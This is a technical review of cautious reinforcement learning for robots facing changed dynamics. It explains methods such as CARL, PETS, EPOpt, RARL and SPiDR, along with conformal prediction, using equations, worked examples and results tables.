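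Changed dynamics are likely to make calibration worse, but direct measurements of this seem to be rare. There is more evidence on the easier problem of detecting that conditions have changed. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) combines forecast errors with an uncertainty estimate and a measure of how well a network can reconstruct the robot's data. The combination did better than forecast errors alone. It ranked an unfamiliar case above a familiar one up to 98% of the time on an autonomous vessel and up to 96% on a mobile robot. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on which unfamiliar conditions the researchers chose to test. Many other detectors in robotics don't separate ignorance from noise, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out, so they may raise an alarm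 over familiar but noisy conditions.

### Intervals with a stated coverage rate

*Conformal prediction* uses the past errors of any model, even a poor one, to build an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, an engineer can record the model's error on 99 test stops and take the 90th smallest. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, there is at least a 90% chance that its error will be no larger than this value. The guarantee no longer applies on ice, where conditions differ from those of the test stops.

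A higher percentile can correct for a limited change in conditions. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a result based on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between old and new conditions is at most 5 percentage points, taking the 95th percentile of past errors restores 90% coverage. Once the distance exceeds 10 points, no percentile is high enough. On the icy road the distance is close to 100 points, because no error in the test stops came near 20 metres. Ice changes the errors to expect in a given state, while the paper applies the result to a milder change, in which a new policy visits different states but the expected errors in each state stay the same.

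Even a small change can substantially raise the error rate of an uncorrected interval. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) constructs a region that should contain a stated share of the states in which a robot's policy fails. By its formula, a shift of 5 percentage points in the distribution of those states can raise the permitted miss rate from 10% to nearly 20%. A change in dynamics that does not alter the distribution does not raise this rate. In either case, someone has to know how large the shift is, which is hard to determine before the robot has entered the new environment.

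*Online* conformal prediction needs no such estimate. It typically widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a success, which gives the right coverage in the long run even when conditions change. But 90% coverage over 1,000 steps allows 100 misses, which could all come at the start, when the agent knows least. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) addresses a different problem, that a robot cannot directly observe the error in its dynamics model. Its guarantee still concerns coverage over time, so it provides little assurance about the first dangerous action.

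### Uncertainty about the reward

The reward can change as well as the dynamics, so an action that used to be harmless may now do damage. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts changes in what the agent observes, which can happen when a camera is moved.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) studies whether an agent that knows the dynamics but is unsure of the reward in new situations can become cautious without anyone labelling states or actions as safe. The agent trains 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward in familiar situations, then improves its policy over 100 rounds of *k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization*. In each round, it draws $N$ of the networks, evaluates its current policy under each, and adjusts the policy to do better under the $k$ that predict the least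 reward for it. The agent is very pessimistic with $k=1$ and $N=20$, and it optimises the average when $k=N$. For large $N$, the objective approaches CVaR with a tail fraction of $k/N$.

In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also "ask for help", which always earns 0.25 points. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed it pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on a single reward network asked for help less than 2% of the time. When it computed a policy for each picture separately, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of handwritten letters. Many of the letters it tried to name looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. On digits, it asked for help only 2% of the time.

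The networks had learned that asking for help always earns the same reward, so their predictions for it agreed even when the picture showed a boot. Their predictions for the other actions differed, so a pessimistic agent preferred to ask for help. The effect was much weaker when the agent computed one policy for all the clothing pictures together, and the help rate fell to 29%. The agent then chose the worst networks by their average over all the pictures, so a network could predict a very low reward for one picture and still not count among the worst. Caution also depended on having enough data. With only 1% of the training digits and some noise in the rewards, greater pessimism did not make the agent more cautious, apparently because the networks had not yet learned that help was reliable.

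The cautious choice was less obvious in other tasks, such as a simple driving game. The agent earned a point for each square it moved forward and lost points for hitting obstacles, with larger losses at higher speeds. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road after training, the non-robust agents almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of their reward networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the pessimistic agents gave those networks more weight.

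These demonstrations from 2021 are small, and their unfamiliar situations looked different from the familiar ones, as a boot does from a digit. But an icy road can produce exactly the same speed and brake readings as a dry one. The algorithm also assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that without this assumption, a sound algorithm would apparently have to consider policies that depend on the entire history, and there are usually far too many of these. The methods of Queeney and colleagues and of Han and Feng make the problem manageable by summarising recent history in an estimate of $z$, but they risk a confident error when the real environment resembles none of the simulated ones.

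## How does CARL plan cautiously, and how well did it work?

CARL uses its ensemble to simulate many possible outcomes of each plan, and in the target environment it gives the bad outcomes extra weight. It has no separate check for unfamiliar physics. Most of the method comes from PETS, an earlier algorithm designed for fast learning rather than safety.

### PETS, the planner underneath

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". It has no policy network. Five probabilistic networks learn the dynamics, and the agent searches for a plan before every action. In the cartpole task, where a cart on a rail has to keep a hinged pole upright, one decision takes these steps:

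1. Draw 400 sequences of 25 actions at random.
2. For each sequence, start 20 simulated copies of the current state, called *particles*. Assign each particle to one of the networks, which predicts a distribution for the next state, and move the particle to a random draw from it. Continue to the end of the sequence.
3. Add up the predicted reward along each particle's path, and score the sequence by the mean over all particles.
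4. Keep the 40 best sequences, draw a new batch that resembles them, and repeat. This search, the *cross-entropy method*, gradually concentrates on promising plans.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence. Then observe the real result, discard the rest of the plan and start again.

If $r^i$ is the total reward of particle $i$ and there are $N$ particles, the score of an action sequence $A$ is

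$$R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i.$$

Replanning at every step keeps the agent from following a plan that has already gone wrong. It also takes a lot of computation, because one round of this search simulates 400 × 20 × 25 = 200,000 transitions to choose a single action.

A particle can keep its network for the whole sequence or switch to a random one at each step. Keeping it is more realistic if the true dynamics don't change between steps. Chua and colleagues found that how they simulated the particles had only a minor effect on performance, and that the choice of model mattered more. But they measured performance by reward, and the effect on safety could be larger, because switching at every step underestimates the danger of consistently weak brakes.

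On the half-cheetah, PETS matched the final performance of two leading model-free algorithms of the time with 8 and 125 times fewer samples. But it scores a plan by the mean reward across its particles, so a crash counts only as a low reward. If one particle in twenty ends in disaster, enough reward in the other nineteen can make up for it.

### Practice in many environments at once

CARL's pretraining is PETS with a different environment in each episode. Zhang and colleagues draw a car width or a pole length at random, let the agent act for one episode, add the transitions to a growing data set, and train the same networks on all of it. The agent acts at random for the first episode or two, then plans with the ordinary mean score, so it runs into catastrophic states as it pursues reward. Pretraining is short, with 50 planned episodes in cartpole and 100 in the driving and half-cheetah tasks.

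One version of CARL also requires each state to be labelled as catastrophic or not. The simulator provides these labels, and the networks learn to predict them along with the next state. The labels cover only the places that a reward-seeking agent happened to visit, so if the agent never approached a stretch of kerb, the training data contains no examples of collisions there.

To see what the driving model had learned, the researchers gave it a fixed series of actions at several stages of pretraining and compared the predicted paths with the true paths of cars of various widths. The predictions matched the true paths more closely as pretraining went on, and the predicted chance of a catastrophe rose towards the edge of the road. The researchers take this as a sign that the ensemble captures epistemic uncertainty about the width. The result suggests that the total spread of the predictions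 was about right for the training cars, but it doesn't show whether that spread came from the networks disagreeing about the width or from each network modelling the width as noise.

### Scoring a plan by its worse half

During adaptation, CARL replaces the mean with one of two cautious scores. The version called CARL (Reward) looks only at the particles that turned out badly:

$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\, r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}(r)} r^i.$$

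Here $v_k(r)$ is the $k$th percentile of the particles' rewards, and $\gamma$ sets the level of caution, from 0 to 100. At $\gamma = 0$ the score is the same as in PETS. Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma = 50$ as a rule of thumb, so the agent ignores the better half of the outcomes. In their released code, *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings*, the planner uses all the particles in pretraining and only the worst 50% in adaptation.

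Suppose a car can cut a corner (plan A) or take it wide (plan B), and the planner simulates each with ten particles.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Particle scores | 100, 98, 96, 94, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, −200 | 59, 58, 57, 56, 55, 54, 53, 52, 51, 50 |
| Mean of all ten | 62.8 | 54.5 |
| Mean of the worst five | 29.6 | 52.0 |

PETS cuts the corner, while CARL (Reward) takes it wide. The formula divides by ten rather than five, giving scores of 14.8 and 26, but this halves every plan's score and so doesn't change the ranking. Plan A would still win narrowly, by 53.75 to 53.5, if the planner ignored only the best two particles, but it loses once the planner ignores three.

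Ignoring the better half of the outcomes is a fairly mild form of caution. It is CVaR with a tail fraction of 50%, so each outcome in the worse half counts twice as much as it does in the mean. If cutting the corner earned 50 points more whenever it succeeded, the worst five particles of plan A would average 69.6. CARL (Reward) would then choose plan A over plan B, even though plan A would still have a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

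Rare dangers may not appear among the particles. If a plan has a 1% chance of ending in a crash, the probability that none of its 20 particles crashes is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. The search makes this worse because, with hundreds of sequences to choose from, it tends to favour those whose particles happened to miss the danger.

A score that depends on the worst particles could also make the opposite error and reject a good plan because one network predicted extreme variation. Chua and colleagues warn that a probabilistic network's predicted noise can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, which can disrupt planning, and such a score is especially sensitive to this.

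CARL (Reward) needs no labels, but it relies on failures producing low rewards. That is reasonable for a car that has to reach a goal, since hitting a wall usually stops it from getting there. It is less reasonable if driving over the kerb counts as a failure but is also the fastest way round a corner.

### Voting on catastrophes

CARL (State) keeps the mean reward and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

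$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A).$$

To compute $g(A)$, each network predicts the probability of a catastrophe at every step of a simulated plan, and votes "yes" if that probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5. The share of "yes" votes is used as the estimated probability of a catastrophe at that step, and $g(A)$ is the sum of these shares over the plan. For example, if five networks predict 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at one step, three vote "yes" and the estimate for that step is 60%.

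The penalty weight is $\lambda = 10{,}000 \times E$, where $E$ is the number of networks. If three of five networks predict failure at one step, the plan loses 50,000 × 0.6 = 30,000 points, or 10,000 for each such vote. Reaching the goal in the driving task earns a bonus of 100, so one vote cancels the bonuses from a hundred successful turns. In effect, the planner picks the plan with the fewest votes and uses reward to break ties.

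Votes from five networks can represent only six probabilities: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Averaging the votes over 20 particles gives steps of 1%, which are still too coarse to represent a risk of 1 in 1,000. The threshold for a "yes" vote causes a larger error than this rounding. If all five networks correctly predict a 3% chance of a crash at each of 25 steps, none of them votes "yes" and the penalty is zero. Yet if the steps are independent, the chance of a crash during the plan is $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or 53%.

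This problem matters here because the networks never observe the car's width. If a move near the edge of the road would make 40% of the training cars touch the edge, well-trained networks will all predict about 40%. At $\beta = 0.5$, none of the five networks votes against the move, but at $\beta = 0.25$ all five do, and the move incurs a 50,000-point penalty. If the target car is wider than any car in training, the move may be certain to cause a collision, but that doesn't affect the vote until the agent has gathered data with the new car.

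Zhang and colleagues relate their penalty to a chance constraint. A planner with a limit $K$ on the summed probabilities would solve

$$\max_A R(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(A) \le K.$$

A standard technique, Lagrangian relaxation, moves the constraint into the objective, which becomes $R(A) - \lambda(g(A) - K)$. Since $\lambda K$ is the same for every plan, it doesn't affect the choice and can be dropped, which leaves CARL's score, $R(A) - \lambda g(A)$. But the penalty enforces a particular limit only if $\lambda$ suits that limit, and finding the right value usually takes some adjustment. CARL fixes $\lambda$ in advance, and the researchers describe $K$ only as a large constant, so an operator can't set a specific limit, such as a 1% risk, and rely on CARL to enforce it.

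This matters most when every plan looks dangerous. Suppose the safest plan has $g(A) = 0.6$. CARL would carry it out, whereas a limit of 0.1 would rule out every plan, and the robot would need some other response, such as stopping or calling for help.

Both versions also plan only a limited number of steps ahead. In the half-cheetah task they plan ten steps at a time, so a fall fifteen steps away does not affect the score, even if it is already unavoidable.

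### Learning in the target environment

After each action in the target environment, the agent adds the result to its data and keeps training its networks on the old and new data together. The settings for caution stay the same, so the agent becomes bolder only if its predictions change. As it learns about the new car, the particles should spread out less and the networks should cast fewer votes.

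The new data are a small part of the total. Ten full-length episodes with a new pole would make up about 16% of the cartpole data (10 of 61 episodes), and the share in the driving task would be 9%. An episode that ends in an early crash adds only a few transitions, so the share is smallest in environments where the agent fails most and has the most to learn.

It is also not entirely clear how much of the model adapts. The pseudocode mentions only the dynamics model at this stage, but the catastrophe prediction is an extra output of the same networks, which suggests that it changes too. This would be essential for the wide car, because its dangerous positions are different.

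### The experiments of 2020

The conference abstract by Zhang and colleagues lists three tasks: cartpole, half-cheetah and driving in the Duckietown simulator. The arXiv version adds a fourth, in which a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotates two Baoding balls in its palm.

| Task | Training environments | Test environments | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
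| Half-cheetah | one random joint disabled | front foot disabled, which did not occur in training | head touches the floor |
| Driving | car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.20 | car touches the edge of the road |
| Ball handling | ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | hand drops a ball |

The environment changes much more in some tasks than in others. The longest test pole is about three times as long as any in training and the widest car is twice as wide, but the largest ball is only 7% bigger.

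The researchers compared CARL with three other methods, running each with ten random seeds. MB + Finetune uses the same kind of model and finetuning as CARL but keeps the ordinary mean score. RARL, a model-free method that trains against an adversary, had 2 or 20 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL. PPO-MAML, a form of meta-learning, had 1,500 times as many. Even so, PPO-MAML did not train stably on driving or ball handling, and RARL could not learn ball handling. PETS couldn't learn ball handling either, so for that task the researchers built CARL and MB + Finetune on PDDM, a similar planner with deterministic networks and a stronger search.

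The failure counts are out of different totals. In the main description, adaptation lasts ten episodes in cartpole, driving and half-cheetah, so an agent can fail at most ten times. The more detailed results for cartpole and driving count failures out of 30, with five test episodes at each of six checkpoints, including one before any adaptation. Ball handling failures are out of 450, with 30 test episodes in each of 15 rounds.

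Each round of ball handling actually contains 35 episodes. The settings list 30 planned and 5 random episodes per round, which would explain the difference. If the 5 random episodes also took place in the target environment, the count of 450 leaves out any balls the hand dropped during them.

### What happened when the agents adapted

Driving was CARL (State)'s clearest success. With the widest car, every other method hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. CARL (State) hit it much less often, its collision rate fell as it adapted, and it was the only method to complete the turn.

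The researchers ran the same networks from the same starting point with and without the catastrophe penalty. The car clipped the corner without the penalty, but with it the car drove more slowly and took a wider turn, sometimes swinging out very wide and reversing before finishing the turn. Since nothing else differed between the runs, this is good evidence that the penalty made the car drive more cautiously.

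The results on cartpole are less encouraging. At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method, including both versions of CARL, failed in every episode. At a length of 2.5, both versions started with higher returns than the other methods and reached a best return above 70 within ten episodes, because they kept the pole up longer before it fell. A successful episode is worth close to 200. CARL therefore delayed failures but hardly reduced their number, which would be little help to a robot that breaks when it falls.

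The penalty also reduced one risk while increasing another in this task. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the cart used much more of the rail to keep the pole upright, which made it more likely to run off the end.

On the half-cheetah, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten episodes and had the fewest catastrophes. MB + Finetune and RARL with 20 times the training came close to 1,200, though the RARL agent hit its head in every episode. CARL (State) had no advantage at the start and pulled ahead about halfway through. The CARL (State) agent was cautious without running slowly. When the disabled foot folded too far back, it recovered by changing the angles of the other joints in the front leg, whereas the ordinary planner did not.

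CARL (Reward) reached only 750 on the same task. The researchers conclude that avoiding low rewards was not enough to keep the head off the floor. One likely reason is that collisions didn't end the episode in pretraining, so the predicted reward may not include the reward the agent loses when a collision does end the episode. Looking only ten steps ahead would make this worse.

CARL (Reward) also did poorly at ball handling, dropping the ball more often than both CARL (State) and MB + Finetune across the range of ball sizes. The change of planner may be partly responsible. It used only three networks, which were deterministic and so predicted no noise. The particles therefore varied little, and the worse half differed little from the rest. With the same planner, CARL (State) dropped the ball less often than MB + Finetune at all six sizes and earned more reward at five of them.

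Caution made CARL (State) do slightly worse than its competitors on poles and cars from the training range. In these familiar conditions, MB + Finetune earned high rewards with few catastrophes.

CARL (State) and MB + Finetune differ in more than caution, because only CARL (State) learned from labels that marked catastrophic states. CARL (Reward) and MB + Finetune have the same information and differ only in how they score plans, so comparing them is a better test of caution. CARL (Reward) did better than MB + Finetune with the longest pole, no better with the widest car, and worse on the half-cheetah. Much of CARL's success therefore seems to come from the catastrophe labels, while pessimism about reward was much less reliable.

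### When more caution did not help

Zhang and colleagues tried voting thresholds $\beta$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found that a lower threshold did not always make the agent safer, even though it makes the networks more likely to vote against a plan.

In the driving task, the most cautious setting, 0.25, did much worse than the other two. The agent often did not turn at all, because it predicted too much risk in any approach to the corner. Sometimes it then hit other parts of the road's edge that it had never encountered in training, because avoiding the familiar danger took it to places where its catastrophe predictions were based on little or no data. The least cautious setting, 0.75, led to the most collisions with wide cars, as expected, but it was the best setting for cars from the training range.

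On the half-cheetah, a threshold of 0.25 gave a higher reward than the other two settings at first, because the agent stayed upright for longer, but its final result was worse. The threshold made little difference in cartpole and ball handling. A setting of 0.5 gave the best results overall, but the researchers could learn this only by letting agents fail in the test environments. Someone with a single expensive robot would have to choose $\beta$ without that information.

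Students at TU Berlin returned to these settings in the winter semester of 2022/23. CARL-blog, their project for a reinforcement learning course, used a slightly modified version of the original code on the cartpole task. It tested CARL (Reward) with $\gamma$ at 30, 50 and 70, and CARL (State) with half, equal and double the original penalty. It ran each setting only once.

At a pole length of 1.0, more caution seemed to help. CARL (State) failed at most once at any penalty setting, and never with the doubled penalty. At 1.5, every agent failed in every round of adaptation except CARL (Reward) with $\gamma = 70$, which avoided failure only in the last round. That agent's best return was over 190, and the next best was about 123. At 2.0, every agent failed in every round.

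The result at 1.0 is weak evidence for a stronger penalty. One vote in one of 20 particles already lowers a plan's score by 500 points, or by 250 if the penalty is halved, while the reward for an entire 25-step plan is only about 25 points. All three penalties should therefore rank the same plans in the same order, and the difference between one failure and none may well have been luck. The failures at 2.0 are easier to explain, because a planner can only choose the safest of the plans it considers. If its model of a long pole is wrong enough, penalizing predicted failures more heavily won't help it identify which plans are actually safe.

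### Later versions of the idea

Other researchers have since changed the planner's score in different ways. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) builds on PETS and subtracts a penalty for variance in the ensemble's predictions. Its planner therefore avoids plans with hard-to-predict outcomes, even if none of those outcomes is a failure.

In *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), predicted noise lowers a plan's score, but disagreement between the networks raises it, because the agent can learn something where they disagree. A separate penalty for predicted safety violations applies whatever the source of the uncertainty. For the driver of a rental car, this would mean trying the brakes on an empty road while keeping well away from the kerb. CARL does not raise a plan's score for what the agent could learn from it.

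CARL uses a fixed penalty, but *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later introduced a method that adjusts the weight on caution. In its experiments, a fixed weight was rarely a good choice, because a low one led to violations and a high one could prevent the agent from learning the task at all.

All of CARL's tests took place in simulation. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) includes experiments on a real robot that has to reach a series of targets. Agents that adapted without regard to safety improved their reward slightly, but then overshot the target, ran into the safety limits and could not recover. Agents that also optimised for safety stayed within the limits on average. When a target lay close to the limit of one of the robot's joints, it was safer to approach more slowly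 or not at all.

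## Can caution be trained in before deployment?

CARL becomes cautious when it arrives in the target environment, where it compares hundreds of plans before every action. Another approach is to train a cautious policy in simulation and leave it unchanged after deployment. Such a policy needs little computation on the robot and is cautious from the first step. But it learns caution only from the simulators, and it can't correct their errors later.

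### Learning from bad runs

Plain domain randomization trains a fixed policy to maximise the average return across simulators. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) instead aims to maximise CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of simulators. Each round of training draws 240 simulators at random, runs the policy once in each, and updates it using only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the runs, or 24 runs when $\epsilon = 10\%$. Learning was unstable when $\epsilon$ was small from the start, so the first 100 rounds used every run.

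Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper whose torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 3,272 |
| Many simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,604 |
| Many simulators, worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,396 |
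| Many simulators, worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 3,083 |

Training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is a good trade for anyone worried about falls. Training on the worst 5% lowered all three figures, possibly because each update then used only 12 runs.

The policy also gained some robustness to a parameter that never varied in training. When every training simulator had the same torso mass, the policy still worked across a broad range of other masses, though less well than one trained with varied masses.

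Designers can't list every way in which a simulator might be wrong. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that many modelling errors act like an extra force. For example, unexpected friction resembles a push against the direction of motion. In their method, RARL, a second network called the adversary learns to push the robot at chosen points, such as the half-cheetah's torso and feet. It receives the negative of the robot's reward, so the two play a zero-sum game:

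$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t^{\mu}, a_t^{\nu})\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the robot's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's. Training alternates between them, improving one while the other stays fixed. On four of five simulated tasks, the resulting policies earned more on average than policies trained without an adversary, even when nothing pushed the robot during the test.

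The strength of the adversary plays the same role as $\epsilon$ in EPOpt. A stronger adversary produces worse cases, but one that is too strong can make the task impossible and the learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the adversary can also learn faster than the robot and apply too much force. To counter this, the paper scores the adversary by the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared force, so pushing harder raises the score only if the cost grows faster than the squared force.

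EPOpt and RARL both treat a fall as lost reward. Neither lets an operator set a separate budget for failures.

### How far can the real cost exceed the simulated cost?

A robust CMDP requires the policy to stay within its cost budget under every plausible version of the dynamics. Such a policy is hard to train at scale. According to As and colleagues, the dynamics that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for cost, and searching for the worst case complicates the training pipeline. Their algorithm, SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), keeps ordinary domain randomization and changes only the cost.

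The simulated cost needs adjusting because its average over simulators can be lower than the real cost. The real robot may resemble one of the simulators with a higher cost, or all the simulators may underestimate the cost. Training can make either problem worse, because a policy optimized for reward may spend much of its time in states where the simulated cost is too low.

As and colleagues bound the shortfall in what they call Lemma 4.1:

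$$C_{p^*}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\hat p_\xi,\pi}}\left[\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\right].$$

- $C_{p^*}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted cost under the real dynamics $p^*$.
- The first term on the right is the same cost averaged over simulators. A simulator has parameters $\xi$, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and its dynamics are $\hat p_\xi$.
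- $D_W$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real next states, or how far one would have to move the simulated outcomes, on average, to match the real ones. If a simulator always places a car 2 centimetres short of where it really ends up, the distance is 2 centimetres.
- $d_{\hat p_\xi,\pi}$ describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action in simulation, with more weight on early steps.
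- $L_C$ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one.
- $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how errors build up over time. It is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

Suppose the future cost changes by at most 0.5 per metre and every prediction is off by 2 centimetres. With a discount factor of 0.9, the real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by at most 9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.09. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit rises to 0.99, because small errors at each step can add up to a large one over a long task.

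The bound counts a simulator's error only in the states that the policy visits, so a policy can lower the bound by avoiding places where the simulators are inaccurate. SPiDR uses this. The bound is much less useful in places like the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres can separate a safe position from a fall. $L_C$ is very large there, and the permitted excess may be too large to be useful to an operator.

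### A penalty for the simulator's errors

SPiDR turns the second term of the lemma into an extra charge at every step. The penalised cost is

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi} D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a).$$

The penalty is based on the error of the worst simulator for each state and action. Costs already add up over an episode, so a penalty of $\gamma L_C D_W$ per step would satisfy the lemma. The penalty used is larger by an extra factor, which only makes the policy more cautious.

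Theorem 4.2 states that a policy which solves the penalised problem is safe in reality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[\tilde C_{\hat p_\xi}(\tilde\pi)\right] \le d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C_{p^*}(\tilde\pi) \le d.$$

By the lemma, every policy's penalised cost in simulation is at least as high as its real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalised cost within the budget $d$ also keeps the real cost within it. The proof requires the expected future cost to vary smoothly, as $L_C$ assumes, and the worst simulator's error to be finite. At least one policy must also be able to meet the penalised budget. The trained policy doesn't have to be optimal, which matters because neural network training rarely guarantees optimality.

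Nobody can compute this penalty, however, because it contains the unknown dynamics $p^*$. SPiDR replaces the error with the disagreement between simulators. At each step, $n$ simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action, and the algorithm adds up the variances of the predictions over all $J$ components of the state:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}).$$

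Here $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of simulator $i$'s prediction. Training uses the cost $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a state with one component, suppose three simulators predict that a car will be at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. The mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. With $\lambda = 10$, the step adds a penalty of 0.4 even if no simulated car hits anything. If a collision counts as 1, five such steps use as much of the budget as two collisions. If the predictions were 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 metres, a tenth of the original spread, the penalty would be a hundredth as large, 0.004.

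Each of SPiDR's simulators has its own fixed parameters, so differences between cars appear directly as disagreement between the simulators. CARL's learned networks can wrongly model those differences as noise.

### When every simulator makes the same mistake

Disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. If none of them models tyre slip, for example, they may agree closely about where a car will be after a sharp turn. The variance is then near zero and the penalty almost disappears, so it does little to discourage a turn that would make the real car slide off the road.

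As and colleagues address this with further assumptions. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\Delta(s,a) \le C_1\,v(s,a) + C_2\,\varepsilon + R_n,$$

where $\Delta(s,a)$ is the worst simulator's error, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $R_n$ shrinks towards zero as the number of simulators $n$ grows. The term $C_2\,\varepsilon$ does not shrink, because $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on the mismatch between the real dynamics and the mixture of simulators. As and colleagues regard some bound on the mismatch as part of the problem they set out to solve, and without one no amount of simulation could guarantee anything about reality.

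But the assumption excludes the tyre example, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something with zero probability in every simulator can happen in reality. If the real car can slide sideways but no simulator can produce a slide, no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

The proof also assumes that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. The variance then never reaches zero, so a large enough $\lambda$ can cover the remaining terms. As and colleagues consider this assumption mild because real systems are noisy. However, it concerns the spread of the simulated predictions, which noise in the real robot does not increase. Designers could add random noise to the simulators, but equal noise everywhere would raise the penalty everywhere without showing where the simulators are wrong.

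In practice, disagreement between simulators can still warn of effects that none of them includes. As and colleagues mapped this disagreement, measured as variance, in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. The variance generally grew with the force applied to the cart, and it was highest when the pole was near upright, where a slight difference in physics can decide which way it falls. The simulators' predictions differ in such unstable states because almost any change affects the outcome, including changes that nobody modelled. Disagreement wouldn't reveal a hidden patch of soft ground, because nothing about an ordinary step onto what looks like firm ground would make the predictions differ.

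### Six simulated tasks and two robots

In their first test of SPiDR, As and colleagues trained policies in one set of simulators and tested them in another. Four of the six tasks involved a cart with a pole, a walker, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The fifth was to navigate around hazards, and the sixth was to drive a race car past obstacles to a goal. Most test environments changed a parameter that had stayed fixed in training, such as the pole's length or the floor's friction.

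SPiDR's average cost was within the budget in all six tasks, while both training in a single simulator and ordinary domain randomization exceeded it in every task. SPiDR's rewards were competitive with the best achievable in the test environment on four tasks, including the race car and the humanoid. In a separate check, the penalty was large enough to cover the difference between training and test costs in every task, though only barely for the humanoid.

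The race car is the most informative case because its training simulators left out the interaction between tyres and ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method that met the budget. One plausible reason is that the training simulators differed in how strongly the car responded to the throttle, so their predictions differed more for fast driving, which is also when tyre forces matter most. Widening the throttle range in domain randomization from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make that method safe.

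They then tested two real machines: a small remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | reach a goal past three obstacles | follow commands to walk and turn |
| Cost | kinetic energy in a collision, plus 1 per step outside the arena | 1 for each step with any joint in the outer quarter of its range |
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
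| Domain randomization | within budget in simulation, far over it in reality | within budget in simulation, far over it in reality |
| SPiDR | within budget in reality | within budget in reality |
| SPiDR's reward | higher than domain randomization's | similar to domain randomization's |

On the race car, caution improved the reward as well. The policy trained with domain randomization often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policy stopped in time. On the Go1, both policies lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality.

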